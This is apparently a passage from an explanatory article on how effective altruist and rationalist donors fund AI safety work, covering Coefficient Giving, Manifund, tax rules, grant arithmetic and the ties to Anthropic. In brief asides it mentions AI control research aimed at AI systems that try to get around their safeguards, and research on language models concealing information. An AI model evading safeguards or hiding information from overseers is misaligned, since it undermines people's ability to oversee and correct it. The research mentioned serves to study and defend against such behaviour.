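# How AI safety work is funded by effective altruist and rationalist donors

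## Who gives to AI safety work, and how a gift reaches it

AI safety work is research, policy work and training meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI systems. Much of it happens in nonprofits that depend on donations, and for most of the field's history a few wealthy people have supplied most of the money. Many of these donors have ties to the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the main funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give some $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. These figures are rough and include a little double counting. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety research, and according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

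### Two communities and a test for causes

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote long series of essays on how to reason well. He also wrote about machines that improve themselves, an idea the statistician I. J. Good had set out in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successor, that the successor could do the same, and that the process might soon become impossible to stop. Readers who found this argument convincing had a reason to donate to AI safety work long before any AI system could do much.

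Effective altruists came to AI safety later and by a different route. They try to use evidence and argument to find how money and careers can do the most good, and at first they focused on global health. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd describes how he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, turned to other problems. A well-chosen health charity can save a child's life for about $3,000, a tiny fraction of the cost in a rich country. Farmed animals seemed even more neglected. The group then considered future generations. If civilisation lasts, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born, so the loss from a catastrophe that ended it would extend far beyond the people it killed. In 2016 the group settled on AI as the most likely source of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

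One can accept the conclusion without the step about future people. Todd estimates that cutting the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point is worth about 80 million lives among people alive now. The argument does depend on the assumption that a donation changes that probability.

Effective altruists handle such questions with a test of importance, neglectedness and tractability, which staff at what is now Coefficient Giving devised. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a product, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

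good done per extra dollar = value of solving the whole problem × share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources × 1 / resources already at work

The last factor is neglectedness. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks they usually do, each doubling of a field's budget solves the same additional share of the problem, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, a problem that receives $10 million a year gets 8 points for neglectedness and one that receives $1 billion gets 4. If a field's funding grows from $10 million to $1 billion a year, the problem must become a hundred times more important or tractable for a new dollar to do as much good as before.

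The scores are easy to distort. A narrowly defined problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and neglect is a good sign only when other people have avoided the problem for bad reasons.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky applied the test for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and he knew of no other private funder on Elon Musk's scale. Tractability had long been his main reservation, because work on such a distant technology could easily come to nothing. He changed his mind partly because AI researchers had described to him technical problems that people could already work on. He also argued that even if the early research proved useless, steady funding would leave a larger number of capable people thinking about the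 problem when it mattered. This argument supports field-building, which means funding training, events and new organisations, even if nobody yet knows which research is worth doing.

Karnofsky also thought a donor could easily do harm here, for instance by provoking crude press coverage and then premature regulation.

### The first donors

Donors began giving to AI safety work well before the formal test. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a key donor between 2004 and 2009, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and his foundation gave $1.6 million in all.

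The institute was very small. According to notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published from an interview with the institute early that year, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and the visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post by someone who had never given to the institute, also examined its funding in public.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made a fortune as a co-founder of Skype, became involved around this time. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Jeremy Kahn (2020) traces Tallinn's concern to an early investment in the AI company DeepMind. But Tallinn credited Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias when he spoke to Nathan Labenz in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, and in an interview that GiveWell (2011) published, he told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute had been the first group to bring the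 problem to his attention. Tallinn's own account seems safer, since it was on record nine years before Kahn's article.

Tallinn gave seed money to people who seemed capable and shared his aims, then gave more if they stuck around and became productive. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects this way and had decided to give faster, reasoning that money might mean nothing once human-level AI existed, so there was no point in dying rich.

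MIRI's *Top Contributors* shows such a donor base after 26 years. There are 4,872 contributors, and Open Philanthropy gave by far the most of those named, $15.9 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors of $500,000 or more, five of whom are cryptocurrency investors or developers. Well over a hundred people gave between $5,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars, and some of them now help direct much larger sums. Ethan Ashkie and Eric Rogstad each gave MIRI a little over $120,000. Ashkie is chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for grants, and Rogstad is on its board. Zvi Mowshowitz ($25,010) and Richard Ngo ($10,055) are evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a newer platform where several funders pool advice.

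Academic researchers had almost no part in this until 2015. In January of that year the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Musk saw the names of leading AI researchers on the letter and pledged $10 million. FLI put $6 million of that into an open competition for grants, the first in the field. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* relayed the call to effective altruists, asking for proposals of 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March. Nearly 300 applicants responded. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Revathi Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million in awards to 37 teams, for work ranging from machines that learn human preferences by observation to human control of autonomous weapons.

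Open Philanthropy gave the extra million after its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. According to its account of the grant, FLI's estimate had led staff to expect significantly more very strong proposals than they found. They attributed this to FLI being both a partner in the work and a fundraiser trying to win their support. FLI had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong teams withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were one reason why few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

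### Four routes from donor to researcher

Suppose Ana, a software engineer, has $100,000 to give, and an independent researcher needs about that much to spend a year studying how language models conceal information.

Ana could pay the researcher directly, as Tallinn did with many of his early grantees. She would keep full control, but she would have to find the researcher, judge the proposal and work out how to pay. She would also probably hear only of people her friends know.

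A foundation employs staff to do this. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, who mostly seek out grantees through their own research. Ana gives too little for them, since they are recruiting donors who give more than $250,000 a year. The researcher may not deal with them either, because in September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that it also funds. A foundation's money can now go through two sets of grantmakers before it reaches a person.

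If Ana gives to a pooled fund, her money joins that of other donors and a manager picks the grants, so she supports many projects but doesn't choose them. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, takes applications all year, typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to answer in six to eight weeks, which would suit this researcher well. The Astralis Foundation also pools money, from more than a dozen donors, but it accepts no unsolicited requests.

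Or Ana could leave the decision to a regrantor, someone with a budget to grant at their own discretion on a donor's behalf. Manifund has run a regranting programme since 2023 and asks donors to add 5 per cent for its costs. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that in 2023 Joel Becker, one of its regrantors, learned that the AI consciousness researcher Rob Long was hesitating to ask for modest support. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

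Manifund argues that a part-timer's first $100,000 of grants, spent on the best things that person happens to know about, will often beat a professional's last $100,000. That general argument seems right, but the numbers supporting it are weaker. Manifund values four regrantors' early $143,000 for the research group Timaeus at $7.6 million today, because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that won a $160 million grant from Coefficient. This measures success by later fundraising, which reveals little about what the research achieved. Manifund also picked this success in hindsight, for an appeal for donations, from the 331 grants listed in its *Where regrantors give*.

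### Tax and lobbying

In the United States, Ana can deduct a gift to a charity from her taxable income, but not a gift to the researcher personally. Donors in her position usually give through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts money for a project, passes it on and takes legal responsibility for how the project spends it, normally for a fee. Manifund does this for its regrants.

If Ana wants the deduction this year but doesn't yet know whom to support, she can open a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. She can't take back what she gives to the account, but she can later recommend grants from it. The charity makes the final decision, though it seldom refuses a recommendation. Federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

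Donors can avoid capital gains tax by contributing shares that have risen in value instead of selling them first. Tallinn gives cryptocurrency for much the same reason. He gave the London AI company Faculty 350 ether and 50 bitcoin, worth about $750,000 at the time, for safety research. Kahn reports that Faculty's accountants had to find someone who knew how to record the cryptocurrency in the company's books.

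Legal form matters most for lobbying. An American charity, a "501(c)(3)" in the tax code, may spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A "501(c)(4)" social welfare organisation may lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. Private foundations face a heavy tax on any lobbying they fund, and charities that host donor-advised funds generally will not pay for it. A group pressing Congress to pass a bill therefore needs donors who give money they have already paid tax on. A donor who has already moved a fortune into a foundation or an advised fund can use that money for research on AI policy, but can do very little with it for such a group.

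Another rule affects charities in any field with few donors. To keep its status as a public charity, an organisation funded by gifts must normally get about a third of its support from the public, and one person's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of its total support. Tallinn said in 2018 that he could not easily give more to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit then helping him to give, because his share would become too large. He did not name the rule, but he probably meant this one.

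### What a gift changes

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar a project receives, given what it already has. Suppose a research group can use $100,000 this year to hire one person and has no use for more. Any further dollar has a marginal value of zero, however good the group's work is. The example also shows a weakness in the idea, because $50,000 would hire nobody and the benefit comes only with the full sum. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that effective altruists' methods assume that benefits vary smoothly with the scale of a charity's work, which is false in many settings.

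The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. To estimate it, Ana has to think about other donors. Ben, for example, might also have $100,000 and like the research group best and a lobbying campaign second. Ana likes the research group too, but thinks the campaign is worthless.

| | Research group receives | Lobbying campaign receives |
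| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana gives nothing | $100,000 from Ben | $0 |
| Ana gives the group $100,000 | $100,000 from Ana | $100,000 from Ben |

Ana gives to the research group, but the only effect is that the campaign gets more money, because Ben now gives to the campaign instead of the research group. Donors call it funging when one donor's gift displaces another's and the second donor's money goes elsewhere. Ben is delighted with the result, but Ana has achieved nothing by her own standards.

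Usually she can't be sure what Ben would do. Suppose he would have filled the gap with probability q, and she thinks his second choice does v times as much good as the research. Each dollar she gives then does (1 − q) + qv times as much good as a dollar that doesn't replace another donor's money. If q is 70 per cent and v is zero, her dollar is worth 30 cents. GiveWell makes similar estimates for malaria grants. It estimates that money the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would otherwise spend elsewhere is worth about 14 per cent as much as money spent on preventive malaria drugs for children.

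The calculation gives Ana a reason to wait for Ben to give first. Ben has the same reason, since he would like her to pay for the research so that he can pay for the campaign. If both wait too long, the group hires nobody, which is worse for each of them than paying.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff had to consider whether their money for the FLI competition would displace other donors'. Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million from the start, so they were unlikely to displace his. Their money also helped FLI get around his requirement that it spend his gift in equal parts over three years, which made it nearly impossible to use the full budget if any of the winning projects were short. Staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funders. They gave the money anyway, because they also wanted the competition as a whole to go well, and feared that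 good academics whose proposals failed for lack of money would be put off working on AI safety.

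## Coefficient Giving: the largest funder

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence that they help people cheaply. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures to give away most of their wealth. Good Ventures and GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs that year to look into causes where the evidence was thinner but a donor might achieve more. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and split from GiveWell in 2017.

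The "Open" in Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's former name, referred partly to publishing. According to the organisation's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), staff in the early years published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, and even wrote about the possible downsides of hiring particular people. They stopped most of this as the organisation grew.

Its AI grants began in 2015 with the extra million for FLI's competition. Two years later it made a much larger and more controversial grant, giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, mainly to gain some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and stayed on it until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy disclosed in its description of the grant that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked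 at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with five other people. Karnofsky married Daniela and had joined the company by early 2025.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because many outsiders confused it with Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. For most of its history, its staff had worked almost entirely for the couple. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had by then helped them give away more than $4 billion, but other donors had also contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. When it changed its name, it also turned its programmes into funds that other large donors can join, though Good Ventures still supplies most of the money.

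### How Coefficient chooses what to fund

Coefficient's staff first choose which causes to support, judging them by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, considers this choice the most important decision a philanthropist makes.

Lead poisoning is easy to assess because the key numbers can be measured or estimated from data. It contributes to about a million deaths a year, and philanthropists used to spend only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1 per cent of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. There are no similar data for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so staff can't use the same calculation to settle whether AI safety is a better use of money than reducing lead poisoning.

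Coefficient therefore divides its money among several "worldviews", meaning sets of moral and factual assumptions that reasonable people might hold. One might give great weight to future generations, another to people alive today and another to animals. Staff try to do as much good as they can with each share, by that worldview's standards. This protects the funder against being entirely wrong, though the size of the shares is still a matter of judgement. Coefficient has recently been generous to both AI and global health. It and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). The 2026 part is $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient plans for AI.

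Within global health, staff set a minimum return for grants, which they call the bar. The unit is the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Staff assume that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year counts as 100 units. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient lowered its bar in 2026 from 2,000 units per dollar to 1,000. A grant that just meets the new bar does ten times as much good as giving the same amount in cash to people living on $500 a year. The bar has to fall when the budget rises quickly, because the funder supports the best projects first and then moves on to less effective ones.

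AI safety has no comparable unit. Staff choose intermediate goals, such as more researchers in a neglected field, then rank possible grants against each other. The bar is the lowest-ranked grant that still gets funded. This makes it hard for an outsider to check a decision, and probably for a colleague on another team too.

Next, staff have to find people to fund. One method is a request for proposals, a public notice describing the work a funder wants. Coefficient's request on AI governance, which Longterm Wiki has a copy of, asked for short expressions of interest in six subject areas, so that applicants didn't have to write a full proposal for an idea with no chance of funding. Two requests were open in November 2026, one for training and other work that builds the field and one for events and programmes on catastrophic risks, effective altruism and related topics. Coefficient promises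 a decision within three months for both.

But nobody good applies to do most of the work that staff want done. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a forum post by Coefficient's staff, lists some of the gaps: policy work in important countries that funders have neglected, better written specifications of how AI models should behave, and software to protect AI companies' models from theft. Staff now spend more of their time working out which organisations should exist and looking for people to run them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and staff closed one request for proposals to free up time for it.

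Once a grantmaker has investigated a proposal, a typical grant needs only one other person's approval. Staff used to need more signatures, but changed this to save time. They approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after first speaking to him. The grant is for starting an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Good Ventures can still turn down a grant that Coefficient's staff would like to make.

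### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky explained the thinking behind many of these grants in a 2016 essay on what he called hits-based giving. Venture capitalists expect most of the companies they back to fail, and make their money from the few that become enormous. Karnofsky argued that philanthropists can likewise fund projects that will probably fail, as long as a success would be large enough to make up for all the failures. A funder who follows this rule can't demand strong evidence or agreement among experts, since projects with both have usually been funded already.

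Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the freedom to take risks is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages, because governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders. Berger applied the same reasoning to AI when he told Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that an effect from AI big enough to justify the attention had seemed possible ten years earlier, though improbable.

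Comparing two of Coefficient's largest grants illustrates the arithmetic. In August 2026, Coefficient and GiveWell gave the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) $276 million for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient paid $212 million of this, its largest grant ever (Coefficient Giving 2026). GiveWell estimates in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* that half of the nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths. The other grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. How likely must Resolution be to prevent a catastrophe for its grant to save as many lives per dollar as the nets?

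- Cost of preventing one death with nets: $276 million / 67,000 = about $4,100.
- Deaths that Resolution must prevent, on average, to match this: $160 million / $4,100 = about 39,000.
- Reduction needed in the chance that everyone dies: 39,000 / 8 billion people = about 1 in 200,000.

If the research has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, success must cut the risk by 1 in 2,000, or a twentieth of a percentage point. The donor would then do as well on average as by buying nets, despite a 99 per cent chance that the $160 million achieves nothing. This calculation counts only people alive now, so anyone who cares about future generations would accept much worse odds.

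This is a good reason to take long odds seriously but a weak case for any particular grant, because nobody has measured the 1 in 2,000. GiveWell can draw on trials of bed nets, but no data can refute a sceptic who thinks Resolution will cut the risk by only 1 in 2 million. On that figure, bed nets are a thousand times more cost-effective.

The comparison with venture capital is also imperfect because an investor can't lose more than the money put in, while a grant can make the world worse. If Resolution had a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk and an equal chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, the expected benefit would be zero. For example, someone who thinks that OpenAI started a reckless race, and that the $30 million grant to it helped, should count that grant as having done great harm, rather than as money that achieved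 nothing.

Some of Coefficient's early grants turned out well. It supported Redwood Research, whose staff developed "AI control", a set of methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to get around its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute now also works on this. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that is now standard in checks on new models, and was an early supporter of MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS's report that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. That share is high, but MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many people that capable and determined might have entered the field anyway.

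### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this work expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. August alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. Manifund describes the $1 billion as the year's allocation to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and other published figures also differ slightly.

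The growth comes largely from bigger grants. Coefficient has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. Its grant to Resolution, led by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, is its largest ever for AI safety. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, after a grant of $36 million in November 2025. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient's staff asked several grantees to come back with larger plans. They encourage organisations to spend more on computing power and to pay salaries that can attract the best people.

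Staff have two main reasons for hurrying. They think AI systems powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years, so research that finishes later may be of no use. They also expect many new donors, whose money will do little good unless there are organisations able to spend it well. An organisation can't hire and train a hundred people in a month, however much money it has. A dollar that helps it grow today is therefore worth more than one that arrives in two years, when there may be plenty of money but too few good managers.

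The second reason holds only if the new money arrives. If it doesn't, Coefficient will have encouraged dozens of organisations to build payrolls that only Coefficient can support.

In September 2026 it went a step further with Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Tailwind offers three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount |
| --- | --- |
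| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more |

The top of this range is more than Coefficient committed to all its AI safety work in 2024. Staff have published a list of initiatives they would like someone to start, and they especially hope to attract people who work at the leading AI companies. Submissions have no deadline, and staff filter out any that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be written by an AI.

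Coefficient's staff say their own time now limits them more than money does. Manifund counts 43 people on teams that make AI grants. If those teams commit $1 billion in a year, that is about $23 million per person.

### Why the largest funder wants competitors

In October 2025, shortly before Coefficient Giving changed its name, its staff asked other donors to enter the field. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that outside donors who come to Coefficient for advice can typically fund work two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants.

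This is partly a sales pitch, since Coefficient was recruiting large donors, but there is a good reason to expect something like it to be true. Good Ventures won't fund certain types of work, such as some conservative groups that could be influential on AI policy. If a donor rules out a whole category regardless of quality, the best projects in that category will usually be better than the weakest project the donor does fund, and another donor can fund them. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from December 2024, listed further gaps. Political campaigns can't take money from foundations at all, and more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to look as if an American organisation was influencing them. Good Ventures had also withdrawn from several areas that year.

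The think tanks are an example of a wider problem with funding policy work. A group that lobbies in Brussels is more persuasive if its donors are European, and a right-of-centre group is more persuasive if its donors are right-of-centre, whereas a malaria charity can buy the same nets with anyone's money. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures. If a group will accept at most half its budget from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures is willing to give more, each dollar from another donor allows the group to accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of one third, the group could accept only 50 cents more.

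Such matches may add less than donors expect, because Good Ventures would have spent the matching dollar on something else, perhaps another AI safety group. The gain is only the difference in value between the two uses.

Staff also admitted that they had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that they were still catching up in 2025. They were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund that pools several donors' money, had been paying for some of this research in the meantime. The best argument in the post seems to me to be that if one organisation makes most of the decisions, its mistakes become the whole field's and may go unnoticed for years, although it is hard to put a number on this.

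The remaining argument is that AI safety gets too little money overall. Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to work on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what Coefficient's staff estimate AI safety received in 2024. But that comparison doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve, and the argument has weakened since Coefficient's budget tripled. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. Given that shortage, a new donor who brings only money adds less than one who also brings a grantmaker with different opinions.

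Having more donors may not make grantees less dependent on Coefficient. It was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025. If they all follow its recommendations, grantees will have more funders but will still have to satisfy the same staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes the same point about the donors expected to emerge from Anthropic.

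### Pressure to agree with the funder

A dominant funder can shape what people in a field think without giving them instructions. Researchers who need a salary tend to choose topics that have won grants before. Those who don't are more likely to leave the field, and after some years the people who remain mostly agree with the funder. Transformer's reporter worries about this kind of groupthink because many of the organisations meant to watch AI companies employ people who share a worldview with the companies' staff. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* records a similar criticism, that the organisation's money had steered biosecurity experts.

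*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a LessWrong post by someone who has helped projects raise about $2 million, argues that Open Philanthropy gave too little to research that could still work on systems far more intelligent than people. The author looked briefly through about five years of its grants and found that the money went heavily to academics and to work on testing AI models and studying their inner workings. In the author's view, staff relied on credentials and other visible signs of merit because few of them could judge theoretical work themselves. The author still thought the organisation probably did more good than harm.

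Coefficient's staff would say that they get few promising applications for most of what they want to fund, while the critic thinks they turn good ones away. Both could be true, because the same staff decide which applications are promising. Results won't settle the matter soon either because, as the critic points out, nobody will find out whether research on superintelligence was any good until it is too late to change the grants.

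An easier partial remedy is for the funder to publish what it won't support. On *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread by Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, a commenter argued that Good Ventures is entitled to refuse right-of-centre policy work but that a funder of its size should be very open about refusing. Someone who cares about that work might then keep a well-paid job and donate, instead of quitting to start an organisation that the largest funder will never support. The LessWrong critic wanted Coefficient to go further and list the projects its grantmakers would have funded if Moskovitz had agreed. I think this is right in principle, though a public list of rejected projects could embarrass the applicants, and some would probably prefer to be left off.

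### Ties to Anthropic

Coefficient has closer ties to Anthropic than to any other AI company. Wikipedia lists Karnofsky as one of Coefficient's five board members. He works at Anthropic, is married to its president and led the latest revision of its policy on catastrophic risks. Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was moving to Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded "Sellout" on Twitter, according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

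Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* gives a very rough estimate of his stake, between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent. That would have been worth $3 billion to $9.5 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. He and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

So Coefficient pays for research and policy work that could affect the value of a company in which its main donor owns shares. Its budget may also depend on the AI industry doing well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and The Next Web points out that the expected new donors' money will come from the same few companies. A crash in AI shares would then cut funding for AI safety just when many organisations in the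 field had expanded. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, because money might matter much less if AI had stalled.

PauseAI US wants an international agreement to pause development of the most advanced AI. Elmore makes the most direct accusation. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She also says its staff lied to her. PauseAI US has a yearly budget of about $440,000, so cost can't have been the obstacle.

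Her only evidence about motives is the refusal itself and the well-known ties. One reader replied that people disagree about more ordinary things, such as whether a movement for a pause would win public support, how much safety research can be done inside AI companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore answered that these disagreements rest on things effective altruists take for granted, chiefly that safety work requires good relations with the companies.

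Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He may well believe this for good reasons, and it also suits his employer. A grantmaker who agreed with him would turn down PauseAI US without any thought of Moskovitz's shares. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which printed Elmore's charge and set out many of the ties described here. That is some evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, that Coefficient punishes criticism of Anthropic, though funding journalism is different from funding a campaign to stop Anthropic's business.

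Berger doesn't seem to have directly answered Elmore's complaint that Coefficient is too friendly to the whole enterprise of building advanced AI. When Smith asked him about the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", he said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and added that it didn't have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said Coefficient shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation and works on many of the same problems. These remarks address whether Coefficient takes sides between the two companies.

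Coefficient gave a more concrete answer to worries about money in October 2026, when it committed to give any equity it receives from AI and biosecurity companies straight to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). It increasingly invests in companies that do safety work, and investors normally receive shares in return. If Coefficient kept those shares, it could profit from the policies it pays people to promote. For example, a rule that required AI companies to buy outside safety checks would raise the value of a firm that sold them. According to AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will by default keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

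This is a real improvement, since nobody at Coefficient or Good Ventures will be able to sell the shares, but it doesn't remove the interest completely. AMF is one of Coefficient's largest grantees, so if the shares do very well, Coefficient could give AMF less of its own money and spend the difference elsewhere. That would take years and depend on many other decisions, so it seems unlikely to influence a grantmaker judging a policy group today.

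The policy's more serious limitation is that it covers only equity from Coefficient's future investments. Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares years earlier, and they are worth far more than anything AMF is likely to receive.

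## The Long-Term Future Fund and the small grants that succeeded it

### Why small requests go unanswered

Coefficient has grown by making larger grants, and its staff are short of time. Both make it harder for a researcher who needs $20,000 to get funding there. For any grant, a grantmaker has to read the proposal, talk to the applicant, consult people who know the work, consider how the project could do harm and get legal approval for the payment. Most of this takes about as long for a small grant as for a large one.

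Suppose a full-time grantmaker works 1,750 hours a year and takes 40 hours to assess a request for $20,000 and 60 hours to assess one for $2 million.

| | Grants of $20,000 | Grants of $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours per grant | 40 | 60 |
| Money granted per hour | $500 | $33,000 |
| Grants needed to give away $1 billion | 50,000 | 500 |
| Staff needed to do it in a year | about 1,140 | about 17 |

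If the funder has plenty of money but too few staff, the small grants must do about 67 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of an hour of staff time. Some may, but a grantmaker can't know which ones without spending the 40 hours.

According to Manifund, Coefficient's public records for 2025 show 232 grants totaling $409 million from its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks. The average grant was about $1.8 million. The same number of $20,000 grants would have totaled about $4.6 million.

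EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds for effective altruist donors, says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. People thinking of starting an organisation have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and many take the job.

A funder who wants to serve these people has to spend fewer hours on each of them, and one way to do that is to use shorter forms. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) tried this in EA Grants, an early programme, but *Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports that the short forms disadvantaged projects that were hard to describe briefly. When staff couldn't judge an application, they asked for more information, which used up some of the time they had saved. Another way is to leave decisions to people who already know the applicant or the subject and so have less to find out.

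### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as one of CEA's pooled funds, when few others were making grants for AI safety. It relied mainly on knowledgeable people. Its managers worked part time and spent most of their week running organisations or doing the kinds of research and policy work that the fund supported. Anyone could apply, including individuals without an organisation.

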